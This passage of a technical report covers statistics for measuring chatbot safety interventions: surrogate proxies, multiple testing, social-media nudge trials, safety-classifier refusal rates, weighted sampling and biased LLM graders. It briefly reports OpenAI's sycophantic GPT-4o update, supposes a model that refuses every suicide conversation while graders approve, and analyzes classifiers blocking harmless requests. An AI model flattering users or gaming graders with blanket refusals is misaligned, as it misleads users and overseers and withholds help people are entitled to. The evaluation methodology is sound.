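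Combining the learned metrics with the main metric and the best existing proxy raised power by up to 210% over the main metric alone, and reached the same significance with as little as an eighth of the sample. Much of that gain came from the existing proxy. Adding the learned metrics to the main metric and proxies raised power by 25% to 30%, and the learned metrics on their own did not clearly beat the best proxy.

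Learning weights for a safety metric would take many past experiments with a known effect on harm, and even large archives contain less information than their size suggests. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, in which only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the main metric was real. Because a few experiments dominated the comparison, the archive provided only about ten experiments' worth of information on a typical candidate proxy. Chance also makes proxies look better than they are. If one arm happens to contain more enthusiastic customers, both the proxy and the main metric rise. The apparent benefit of decisions was 0.562 when Provenzano scored them on the same customers whose data had informed them, but 0.249 when scored on different customers from the same experiments.

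### Proxies and surrogate outcomes

A proxy metric stands in for an outcome that is too slow, rare or noisy to measure directly. Medical researchers call it a surrogate outcome. The rate of bad replies is already a proxy, since the developer's real aim is to reduce harm to people. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), a study from Google, says a proxy should have sensitivity, the ability to show significant effects, and directionality, which means that the proxy and the real outcome improve or worsen together. The study found that proxies with more of one property tend to have less of the other.

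A proxy is a valid substitute if the intervention affects the outcome only through the proxy. The outcome must then have the same distribution in both arms among cases with the same proxy value. *PROXIMA* (2026) traces the formal criteria to the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. For the product at the start of this section, a fall in *b* reduces harm by the same proportion if *q* and *h* are the same in both arms and replies graded as good cause no harm. The filter that blocks only mild failures violates these conditions because it changes *h*. A model that learns to refuse every conversation about suicide also violates them if graders accept the refusals and users come to harm afterwards.

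Weaker conditions are enough if the developer only wants to know the direction of the effect. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three: higher values of the proxy must go with better outcomes, the intervention must raise the proxy across its whole distribution, and any effect that bypasses the proxy must not be harmful. The last is usually the doubtful one, and the developer cannot test it with data on the proxy alone.

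The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic case of a misleading proxy. Patients who have many premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, the trial assigned patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation* reports that treatment was associated with higher cardiovascular mortality, even though these drugs effectively suppress premature beats. Such drugs can themselves cause dangerous heart rhythms, which a count of premature beats does not capture.

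Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), a strong correlation between proxy and outcome does not rule it out. Knowing that the proxy causes better outcomes does not rule out the paradox either, since the treatment may do harm by another route. User approval was a misleading proxy of this kind when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025.

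Proxies can still work well for familiar kinds of changes. *PROXIMA* cites a check at Netflix on 200 experiments with 1,098 arms. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time. Of the launches the predictions supported, 79% were also supported by the 63-day results.

More data does not make a bad proxy reliable. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, simulated changes with no effect on the main outcome. The proxy alone gave a false positive more than 5% of the time, and its error rate rose with the sample size, except when its true effects matched the main outcome's perfectly. This happens because a large sample reliably detects that the proxy moved, even when the main outcome has not changed. Chou proposes deciding by a weighted average of the two and shifting weight to the main outcome as the sample grows. In a Netflix program with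 clicks as the proxy for plays, the best weight on clicks was 52% at 5 million users per arm and about 10% at 25 million. A chatbot developer seldom observes real harm, so this method is rarely available for safety. The developer has to defend the proxy with other evidence, such as expert review of whether the replies that disappeared were the dangerous ones.

### The price of many metrics

Each part the developer tests separately adds another chance of a false alarm. LinkedIn's platform computed about 4,500 metrics per experiment in 2018. If a change had no effect, about 225 would still be significant at the 5% level. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. If the tests for these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

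The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The significance threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, so reaching 80% power takes about 1.9 times as many events. Detecting a 10% reduction would take 1,570 events in the control arm if it were the only test, but takes about 3,000 if it is one of 20.

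A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results the analyst reports as significant. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) apply it at Snap in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, where they run many tests to find which kinds of users a change affects. In the standard procedure for 20 tests, the analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and none of the others meets its limit, the analyst accepts three results, compared with one under Bonferroni.

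To confirm that an intervention works, it is usually better to choose one metric in advance, such as the rate of bad replies after each user's first risky prompt. The developer can test that metric at the full 5% significance level, without correcting for multiple comparisons, and use the other parts to help explain the result. When the developer is searching for unexpected harm, a single metric would miss increases in other categories, and a strict correction would miss moderate ones. The developer can instead control the false discovery rate, accept some false alarms, and retest each flagged category on new data.

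## What randomized tests in live products have found

Social media companies and academic researchers have run large randomized tests of safety interventions and mostly found reductions of 2% to 7%. Published accounts of tests on AI products are much less detailed.

### Accuracy prompts on Facebook and Twitter

An accuracy prompt is a short message that reminds people to consider whether a post is true before they share it. A platform can show it to anyone because it doesn't require fact-checking individual posts. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested such prompts as advertisements on 33,043,471 Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*.

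A research team at Meta ran the Facebook experiment in the United States in early 2023. Over three weeks, treated users saw an accuracy prompt in an average of 3.2 ad slots. The system chose slots for control users in the same way but filled them with ordinary ads, so the analysts could compare the same moment in both groups. The main outcome was whether a user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first of these slots. A post counted as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of Facebook users or Meta's classifier had flagged it.

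The prompt lowered this probability by 0.057 percentage points (95% interval 0.018 to 0.096) among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment. The relative reduction was 2.6%, which implies a rate of about 2.2% in the control arm. Detecting a 2.6% reduction takes about 23,000 events in the control arm by the formula 15.7/*r*², and the roughly one million recent sharers in that arm produced about that many. The estimated effect was close to zero among users who had not recently shared misinformation.

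Lin, Garro and colleagues found no significant effect over the full three weeks. The estimate for all users was a fall of 0.012 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.036 to a rise of 0.012. The fall in the first hour had been 0.0038 points. If all the prompts, an average of 3.2, worked equally well and nobody made up for a missed share later, the total fall would be about 0.012 points, so the three-week estimate matches what short-lived effects would produce. But many more people share something false in three weeks than in an hour, and the standard error was nearly eight times as large as in the first hour. Detecting this effect reliably over three weeks would take about 270 million users.

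An academic team ran the Twitter study, which used ads to show users about three prompts a day for 8 to 22 days. It combined three experiments on very active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about a "deep state" or hashtags from an anti-vaccination protest in Canada. Users assigned to see the ads shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control arm, with an interval from 1.3% to 6.0%. Only about 60% of them saw an ad. If the campaign had no effect on the rest, the reduction among those who saw an ad was 6.3%. A platform that wants to know what such a campaign would achieve needs the lower figure, because it includes the users the ads didn't reach.

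A fourth experiment covered 81,290 less active users who had shared low-quality links only longer ago. It found no significant effect. Adding these users to the other three experiments more than doubled the sample but shrank the estimated reduction to 0.8%, with an interval from a 2.5% reduction to a 0.8% increase.

### A prompt to reconsider an offensive reply

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) tested a prompt that asked Twitter users to review a reply before posting it if a classifier had flagged it as likely to be offensive. Users could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. Twitter assigned users to an arm when they first wrote such a reply, so the analysis included only people the prompt could affect. The experiment ran for six weeks in 2021 and enrolled 219,052 users.

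Treated users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 sent by control users. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 4% to 9% for this reduction. After seeing the prompt, users sent 69% of replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of the edits, only 37% made the reply less offensive. The prompt also affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer treated users wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. However, users were most likely to edit or cancel the first time they saw the prompt, so a six-week average may overstate the effect over a year.

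Users in the control arm sent about 680,000 offensive replies, but the variance per user was 54 times what independent events would produce, because some users sent far more than others. The comparison was therefore only about as precise as one with 12,500 independent events in each arm. The minimum detectable effect was about 3.5%, compared with about half a percent if the replies had been independent. Adjusting for each user's earlier replies might have removed much of this variance.

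### Stated intentions in Kenya and Nigeria

Some studies ask people what they would share instead of observing what they actually share. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, recruited participants through Facebook ads. A Messenger chatbot showed them true and false posts about COVID-19 and asked which they wanted to share.

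In the first stage, 4,761 participants each saw one of 40 combinations of treatments. An algorithm gradually assigned more people to the treatments that had worked best for similar participants. Some combinations had as few as 89 participants, so part of the apparent winners' lead was probably luck. The researchers therefore tested the leading treatments again on 10,531 new participants.

In this second stage, a nudge to consider accuracy lowered intentions to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points (interval 0.35 to 4.2), a relative reduction of 4.9%. Warning flags and links to related articles had no detectable effect. A few thousand people per comparison were enough because the outcome was common, with participants in the control arm wanting to share nearly half of the false posts. The researchers also adjusted for answers given before the treatment, which cut the standard error by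 about 20% and therefore reduced the required sample size by about 36%.

Intentions are easier to measure than behavior, but effects on intentions may not fully carry over to behavior. Lin, Garro and colleagues report that accuracy prompts in survey experiments typically reduce intentions to share false posts by 9% to 10%, well above the reductions in their own field results. In a survey, every participant sees the prompt and the researchers know which posts are false.

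### What made effects of a few percent visible

The relative intervals below treat the control rate as known exactly.

| Intervention | Users analyzed | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt on Facebook | About 2.1 million recent sharers | Sharing any misinformation within an hour | 2.6% | 0.8% to 4.4% |
| Accuracy prompts on Twitter | 75,763 | Low-quality content shared over 8 to 22 days | 3.7% | 1.3% to 6.0% |
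| Reconsideration prompt on Twitter | 219,052 | Offensive replies over six weeks | 6.4% | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| Accuracy nudge on Messenger | 10,531, split among several arms | Intention to share false posts | 4.9% | 0.8% to 9.0% |

Large samples only partly explain how these trials could detect such small effects. The Facebook analysts also used a short window, which caught the effect before weeks of unrelated sharing could hide it. Targeting helped in all the field trials, more by reducing the number of users needed than by improving precision. On Facebook, recent sharers were 6.5% of the sample but produced about two-thirds of the events. Restricting the analysis to them moved the estimate only modestly, from 2.4 to 2.9 standard errors from zero, but a platform could have run almost the same test with a fifteenth of the users.

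These trials also had outcomes that were easy to label and fairly common. Software could classify millions of posts, and 2.2% of the targeted Facebook users shared misinformation within a single hour. A chatbot developer trying to detect a 2.6% reduction in self-harm failures would need the same 23,000 events in the control arm. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns, the developer would have to grade about 630 million turns per arm.

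### How often safety classifiers refuse harmless requests

AI companies have published more about the side effects of safety interventions on real traffic than about the harm those interventions prevent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that checks users' messages and Claude's replies and blocks dangerous content. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant.

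The size of the effect that such a test can detect depends on the baseline, the share of conversations that Claude refuses without the classifiers. The text of Anthropic's announcement gives the increase but not the baseline. However, Anthropic calculated its error bars with the standard formula for a proportion, which limits the possible baselines. If the two refusal rates were compared as independent samples of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 points would fail to reach significance only if the baseline were above about 0.76%. The table shows what the comparison could detect at two plausible baselines.

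| Baseline refusal rate | 95% interval for the increase, in points | Chance of detecting a true increase of 0.38 points | Increase detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.05 to 0.81 | 42% | 0.64 points |
| 2% | −0.19 to 0.95 | 25% | 0.86 points |

Analyzed this way, the test would miss a 0.38-point increase more than half the time. It would need 13,000 to 23,000 conversations per group to reach 80% power.

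A better analysis of the same data was probably available. If the test applied both systems to the same conversations, the analyst can look only at those where the outcome changed. Classifiers can only add refusals, so if Claude's own replies stayed the same, all 19 changes went from an answer to a refusal. The coin-toss method gives a probability of about 1 in 260,000 for such a one-sided result if the classifiers had no effect. The increase would therefore be clearly real, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.59 points. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic generated new replies for each system, because some refusals would then appear or disappear by chance.

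Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries for a later system, based on one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, which comes from comparing 0.05 with 0.38, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38 is the percentage-point difference between refusal rates with and without the classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the 0.05% is the share of traffic that the classifiers flagged in a shadow deployment, where a system runs on live traffic without acting on it. This share can include dangerous requests that the classifiers were right to flag and requests that Claude would have refused anyway. The 0.05% also comes from a different model and a later period.

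The classifiers cannot add more refusals than they have flags, so in that month's traffic they would have added at most 0.05 percentage points. This is well below 0.23 points, the lower end of the paired interval for the earlier system, so the newer one very likely blocks fewer harmless requests, even though 87% is not a measured effect. A rate of 0.05% still means up to 50 blocked requests per 100,000, more than the number of harmful replies in many of the categories OpenAI tracks.

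### Good results on the wrong metrics

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after an A/B test showed users liked it. OpenAI says such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Its other evaluations had also looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

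A larger test would not have prevented this mistake, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the new model. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please people too much.

A small test that measured sycophancy directly could have done better. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 10%, about 430 replies from each model, scored by an accurate grader, would have been enough to detect the change with 80% power. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block releases over concerns about behavior even when A/B tests look good.

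### Showing that ordinary use did not suffer

Finding no significant change in ordinary use does not rule out an unacceptable loss. A non-inferiority test therefore starts by assuming that the loss is at least as large as a margin the developer chose in advance. The intervention passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. In practice, the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie on the acceptable side of the margin.

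Whether Anthropic's earlier classifier system passes depends on the margin. The paired interval for the increase in refusals is 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, so the system would pass with a margin of 1 extra refusal per 100 conversations but fail with a margin of 1 per 200.

Two of the social media trials provide good evidence of this kind, although the researchers reported it as finding no significant effect. In the trial by Katsaros and colleagues, treated users sent 1.3% more total replies than control users, with an interval of −1.1% to +3.8%. On Facebook, the effect of accuracy prompts on other posts by recent sharers had an interval of −1.4% to +0.3%. Both interventions would pass with a margin of 2%.

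A non-inferiority test needs more data if the intervention does cause some loss, because the test has to distinguish the true loss from the margin. Suppose the baseline refusal rate is 1%, the margin is 0.5 percentage points and the developer compares independent samples. If the intervention adds no refusals, about 6,200 conversations per arm give 80% power. If it adds 0.38 points, the true increase is only 0.12 points below the margin, and the test needs about 130,000 conversations per arm for the same power.

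Companies usually check several guardrail metrics, which are measures of ordinary use that a change must not damage. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) points out that a harmless change can easily fail if it has to pass every test. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, a harmless change has less than an 11% chance of passing them all (0.8¹⁰). Raising that chance to 80% requires about 98% power for each test, which takes twice the sample. The significance level doesn't need to be corrected for the number of metrics, because a change that damages one metric still has to pass the test for that metric.

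In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses when it recognizes a serious risk in a later one. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in internal tests imitating such situations across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI also tested the summaries in everyday chats and found "no meaningful user preference" between replies with and without them, a claim that calls for a non-inferiority test.

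The company did not publish the number of comparisons, a confidence interval or how large a preference it would consider meaningful. If users compared 1,000 pairs of replies and split evenly, the interval would run from 47% to 53%. It would take about 19,600 comparisons to rule out that fewer than 49% of users prefer the replies with summaries. The company's wording could describe a test of either size. Even a very precise result would measure only which replies users like.

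### When one arm affects the other

All these comparisons assume that a user's outcome depends only on that user's own arm. Violations of this assumption, called interference, can make an intervention look better or worse than it is.

Abusive users can cause interference by switching accounts. Suppose each arm would normally have 1,000 harmful requests, and an intervention bans the accounts behind 400 of those in the treated arm. If the banned users keep opening new accounts until one lands in the control arm, the treated arm ends up with 600 harmful requests and the control arm with 1,400. The experiment shows a 57% reduction, although the total is still 2,000. If the developer then bans such accounts everywhere and nobody finds another way around the ban, the reduction will be 40%.

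On social networks, the bias often goes the other way. Lin, Garro and colleagues note that when a treated user decides not to share a false post, control users are less likely to see it and share it. Misinformation then falls in both arms, and the difference between them understates the effect the prompt would have if everyone saw it.

Katsaros and colleagues looked for such an effect in replies from people outside the experiment. Among replies to tweets that had qualified for a prompt, 2.9% were offensive when the tweet's author was in the treated arm and 3.1% when the author was in the control arm, a relative reduction of 5.8% (*p* = 0.02). This suggests that the prompt improved the conversations that followed, although treated users had cancelled 9% of their prompted tweets, which therefore could not receive replies. If they tended to cancel the most provocative ones, part of the difference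 comes from comparing different sets of tweets.

The usual remedy is cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups of connected users to the same arm. For account switching, a cluster can be all the accounts that share a device or phone number. These clusters are small, so the loss of power is modest. With two accounts per cluster and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5, so the experiment needs 1.5 times as many accounts for the same power. The method is limited by how well the developer can identify which accounts belong together.

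Containing the spread of posts takes much larger clusters, such as towns or communities of people who follow one another. With 1,000 users per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11. The reconsideration trial's confidence interval would then have run from a 14% fall to a 1% rise, so its 6.4% reduction would not have been significant. Matching the original precision would take about 2.4 million users instead of 219,052. Some interference would remain, because people have contacts outside their own cluster.

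## Estimating rare violations by weighted sampling and automated grading

In the social media trials, software could label millions of posts, but judging a chatbot's replies takes a more careful reader, who would find very few failures in a uniform sample. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, graders would read about 27,000 turns for each failure. Since precision depends on the number of failures, they would spend nearly all their effort on turns that add almost no information.

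With weighted sampling, a developer samples risky turns more often and corrects for this afterwards, which reduces the number of items to grade without biasing the result. Using a language model as the grader lowers the cost per item, but when violations are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real violations.

### Pinterest's daily samples

The image-sharing platform Pinterest combines the two methods. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of a day's views went to content that violates a given policy.

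The first step is to decide how likely each post is to enter the sample. Post *j* has *Cⱼ* views and a risk score *sⱼ* from Pinterest's existing safety models. Its sampling weight is

*wⱼ* = *Cⱼ* × (*sⱼ* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a small positive number that gives every post some chance of selection. The probability *pⱼ* of picking post *j* in one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

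A language model then reads each sampled post along with the policy and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The risk score affects only which posts the model reads. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model's labels have to come close enough to the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, humans keep checking a random part of the daily sample.

The last step is to undo the oversampling with the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, which dates from 1943. Let *Yᵢ* be 1 if sampled post *i* violates the policy and 0 if not. Then

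estimated prevalence = Σ(*Cᵢ* × *Yᵢ*/*pᵢ*) / Σ(*Cᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

with both sums over the sampled posts. Because *pᵢ* is proportional to views times risk score (ignoring the tiny *ε*), the views cancel, and each sampled post counts in proportion to one divided by its score. Suppose the sample contains ten posts:

| Posts sampled | Risk score | Weight of each post | Total weight | Violations | Weight of violations |
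|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the ten posts are violations, but the estimated prevalence is 4/510, or 0.8%. If one of the low-risk posts had also been a violation, the estimate would have been 104/510, or 20%. The method is right on average over many samples, but a single violation with a low score can dominate the estimate from a small sample.

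To watch for this problem, Pinterest computes an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 510²/50,020, or 5.2, so the ten posts give an estimate of the average weight that is no more precise than one from about five equally weighted posts.

Dobi and colleagues tested the tradeoff in a simulation with 10,000 labels. Sampling by views multiplied by the risk score, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling by views alone would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few posts with very large weights determined each estimate.

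The effective sample size is only a warning sign, and the number of violations found matters more for the width of the interval. The effective sample size was 43% of the number of labels when sampling by the plain score, compared with 100% when sampling by views. A common approximation treats it as the real sample size and would have predicted a wider interval for the plain score, but the interval was much narrower. When the simulated risk scores became much less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased and the effective sample size hardly changed, but the interval widened by 63% because the sample contained fewer violations.

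### Savings, alerts and what Pinterest keeps confidential

According to Dobi and colleagues, labeling with the language model was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, at comparable quality. In three policy areas, sampling with risk scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

These figures are all relative. Pinterest does not publish its prevalence levels for sensitive policies or the quality of its models for each policy, so outsiders cannot tell how rare the violations are or how many of the measured ones are false alarms.

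The company averages the daily estimates over seven days and alerts an employee if the weekly figure shifts by more than the minimum detectable effect, which is typically 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. This threshold is stricter than that of an ordinary significance test. If sampling is the only source of noise, a shift exactly as large as the minimum detectable effect sets off the alert only half the time, because the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true value. An 80% chance of an alert requires a shift about 1.3 times as large. The stricter threshold makes false alerts rare, with only about 0.5% of comparisons between two weeks setting one off when nothing has changed.

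Dobi and colleagues add that changes in the mix of topics and in the quality of labels often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and collecting more labels does not help with either. When an alert fires, Pinterest therefore relabels the same posts and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting that the change is real.

The published thresholds also suggest how different this problem is from a chatbot's rarest failures. By the earlier formula, detecting a 5% change takes about 6,280 violations in each period, or about 900 a day. Where Pinterest achieves this with 10,000 labels a day, at least 9% of the sampled posts must be violations. For self-harm failures, an elevenfold enrichment would raise the rate in the sample from 3.7 to about 41 per 100,000, or four failures in 10,000 labels. Detecting a 10% reduction would then take roughly 4 million graded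 turns per arm at best, instead of 42 million. (Estimating the rate of outputs too rare to appear in the logs at all takes other methods.)

### Reusing one set of labels for many experiments

Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once, too many to label a sample for every arm. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest instead divides posts into buckets by risk score and uses its daily labels to estimate the prevalence of violations in each bucket. It then estimates the prevalence for each arm by averaging the bucket prevalences, weighted by the share of the arm's views in each bucket.

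In one experiment, direct labeling gave a prevalence of 3.83% in the control arm and 3.67% in the treated arm, not a significant difference. The bucket method showed a relative reduction of about 4%, and the daily differences were negative so consistently that a sign test gave a p-value below 0.001. That p-value is probably too small, because the test treats days as independent. Each arm has the same users every day, so a chance difference between the groups can persist for the whole experiment.

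The method also assumes that the prevalence within each bucket is the same in both arms. This assumption is less likely to hold when the intervention itself uses the risk score. When Pinterest filtered out posts with high scores in two categories, the bucket method estimated reductions of 27% and 36%, compared with 19% and 24% from direct labeling. Xu and colleagues consider these results consistent in sign and magnitude, but a developer who wants to know the size of an effect should label a sample from each arm.

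### When false alarms outnumber violations

Let *θ* be the true prevalence, *r* the grader's sensitivity (the share of violations it catches) and *f* its false positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags). The measured rate is then

measured rate = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*θ* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

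In an example calculated for this report, 5 in 100,000 items are violations, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. An intervention then prevents half of the violations.

| Per 100,000 items | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 5 | 2.5 |
| Violations the grader catches | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
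| Measured rate | 104.5 | 102.25 |

The true rate falls by 50%, but the measured rate falls by only about 2%. By the sample size rule, detecting the change with perfect labels would take about 1.26 million items per arm. With this grader it takes about 32 million, or 26 times as many. (Using each arm's own variance, the ratio is 34.)

The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the right level, since (104.5 − 100)/0.899 is 5. But it divides both the difference between the arms and its standard error by 0.899, so it does not restore the lost precision, and the test has the same power as before.

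The correction also requires a very precise estimate of *f*. If humans check 100,000 harmless items and find 100 false alarms, the standard error of that count is 10, twice the number of true violations. The 95% interval for the corrected prevalence would run from below zero to about 27 per 100,000. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to find similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers, and it sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the measured rate falls below the false positive rate.

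Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's bias approaches the minimum detectable effect. In the example, *f* is 96% of the measured rate.

A cheaper remedy is to have humans review every item the grader flags. If they make no mistakes, only the 4.5 and 2.25 true violations per 100,000 remain. Detecting the halving then takes about 1.4 million machine-graded items per arm, of which humans would read fewer than 1,500. Violations the grader misses still go uncounted, but this does not change the relative effect if the grader misses the same share in both arms.

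### Combining machine labels with human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general way to use an imperfect grader. The analyst averages the machine labels over a large sample, then corrects this average with the mean difference between human and machine labels in a small random sample.

Suppose a grader labels 6.0% of a million replies sycophantic. Humans label a random 2,000 of those replies and find 5.0% sycophantic, while the grader flags 6.2% of the same 2,000. The grader's rate is 1.2 points too high in this sample, so the estimate for all replies is 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8%. If humans and the grader disagree on 3% of replies, the standard error is about 0.39 points, compared with 0.49 for the human labels alone. The method stays valid however bad the grader is, but a poor grader can make the confidence interval wider than it would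 be with the human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine labels a weight that the analyst estimates from the data. The weight works like *θ* in CUPED, with the machine label as the covariate, so a useless grader gets a weight near zero.

For the rare violation in the previous example, the original method has about 20 times the variance of using the human labels alone. Adding the machine labels with the best weight reduces the human-only variance by just 4%. If the false positive rate were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the reduction would be about 74%. For rare harms, a developer gains far more by reducing false alarms than by raising sensitivity from 90% to 95%.

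Statisticians disagree about which correction is best. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains unbiased when violations are more common in the human-labeled set than in the data of interest, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Chen and Lu's result assumes that humans label a random sample of the data of interest, and a developer who can arrange this has little reason to use Rogan-Gladen.

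Lee and colleagues also give confidence intervals that include the uncertainty about the grader's error rates, and examine when a corrected grader beats human labels alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless items it passes) are equal, both must be above about 85% for this to happen, even with unlimited machine labels and a prevalence of 50%, where the grader helps most. None of the seven language models they tested was accurate enough on the Chatbot Arena benchmark, where the task is to predict which of two replies people prefer, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

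### When the intervention changes the grader's errors

If the grader makes each kind of error at the same rate in both arms, the errors shrink the measured effect but do not reverse it. Safety interventions, however, often change the style of replies. A new model may apologize more, write longer answers or mention a hotline, and the grader may score such replies differently even when they are equally harmful.

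Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from the music service Spotify, gives an example. A grader recognizes 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones. A new version raises the share of good replies by 2 percentage points to 65%, but the grader recognizes only 87% of its good replies. The measured change is

0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points.

The product improved, but the experiment shows that it got worse. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

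When violations are rare, a much smaller shift is enough. In the example where the true rate halves, the measured rates would be equal if the false positive rate were 0.10225% in the treated arm and 0.1% in the control arm. That is about two extra false positives per 100,000 items, far too few to notice in an ordinary test of the grader.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how strongly style affects safety grading. They added an apology to the beginning of replies to safety-related prompts and asked 11 language models whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The rest of the text was identical, so the correct answer was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the apologetic version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared replies from two different models, where adding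 an apology to one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 points. Combining several graders reduced the problem but did not remove it, and graders that agreed more with humans were not always less sensitive to style. The graders date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better, but developers should still test for the problem.

Overall accuracy can hide such differences. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then varied how strongly a follow-up message pressed for an answer. The automatic grader had an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and misses) of 0.916 out of 1, but its observed false positive rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six kinds of message. With 48 replies for each kind, this spread could be due to chance.

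In a second, more conclusive check on 300 matched cases, the grader found false claims 9.3 points more often after a message expressing certainty than after a neutral one. A separate language model, whose labels Crayton used as the reference, found them only 2.3 points more often, with an interval that included zero. Relative to that reference, the grader overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). No person checked the reference labels, so the study shows that the choice of grader can change a comparison, but it does not show which labels were right.

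Correcting both arms with one shared set of error rates can make the estimated difference between them less accurate than leaving the grades uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader was much less reliable on its answers. The raw grades put it 12 to 13 points behind, and a shared Rogan-Gladen correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends that developers report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and say whether the models share a correction.

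### Blind human labels in both arms

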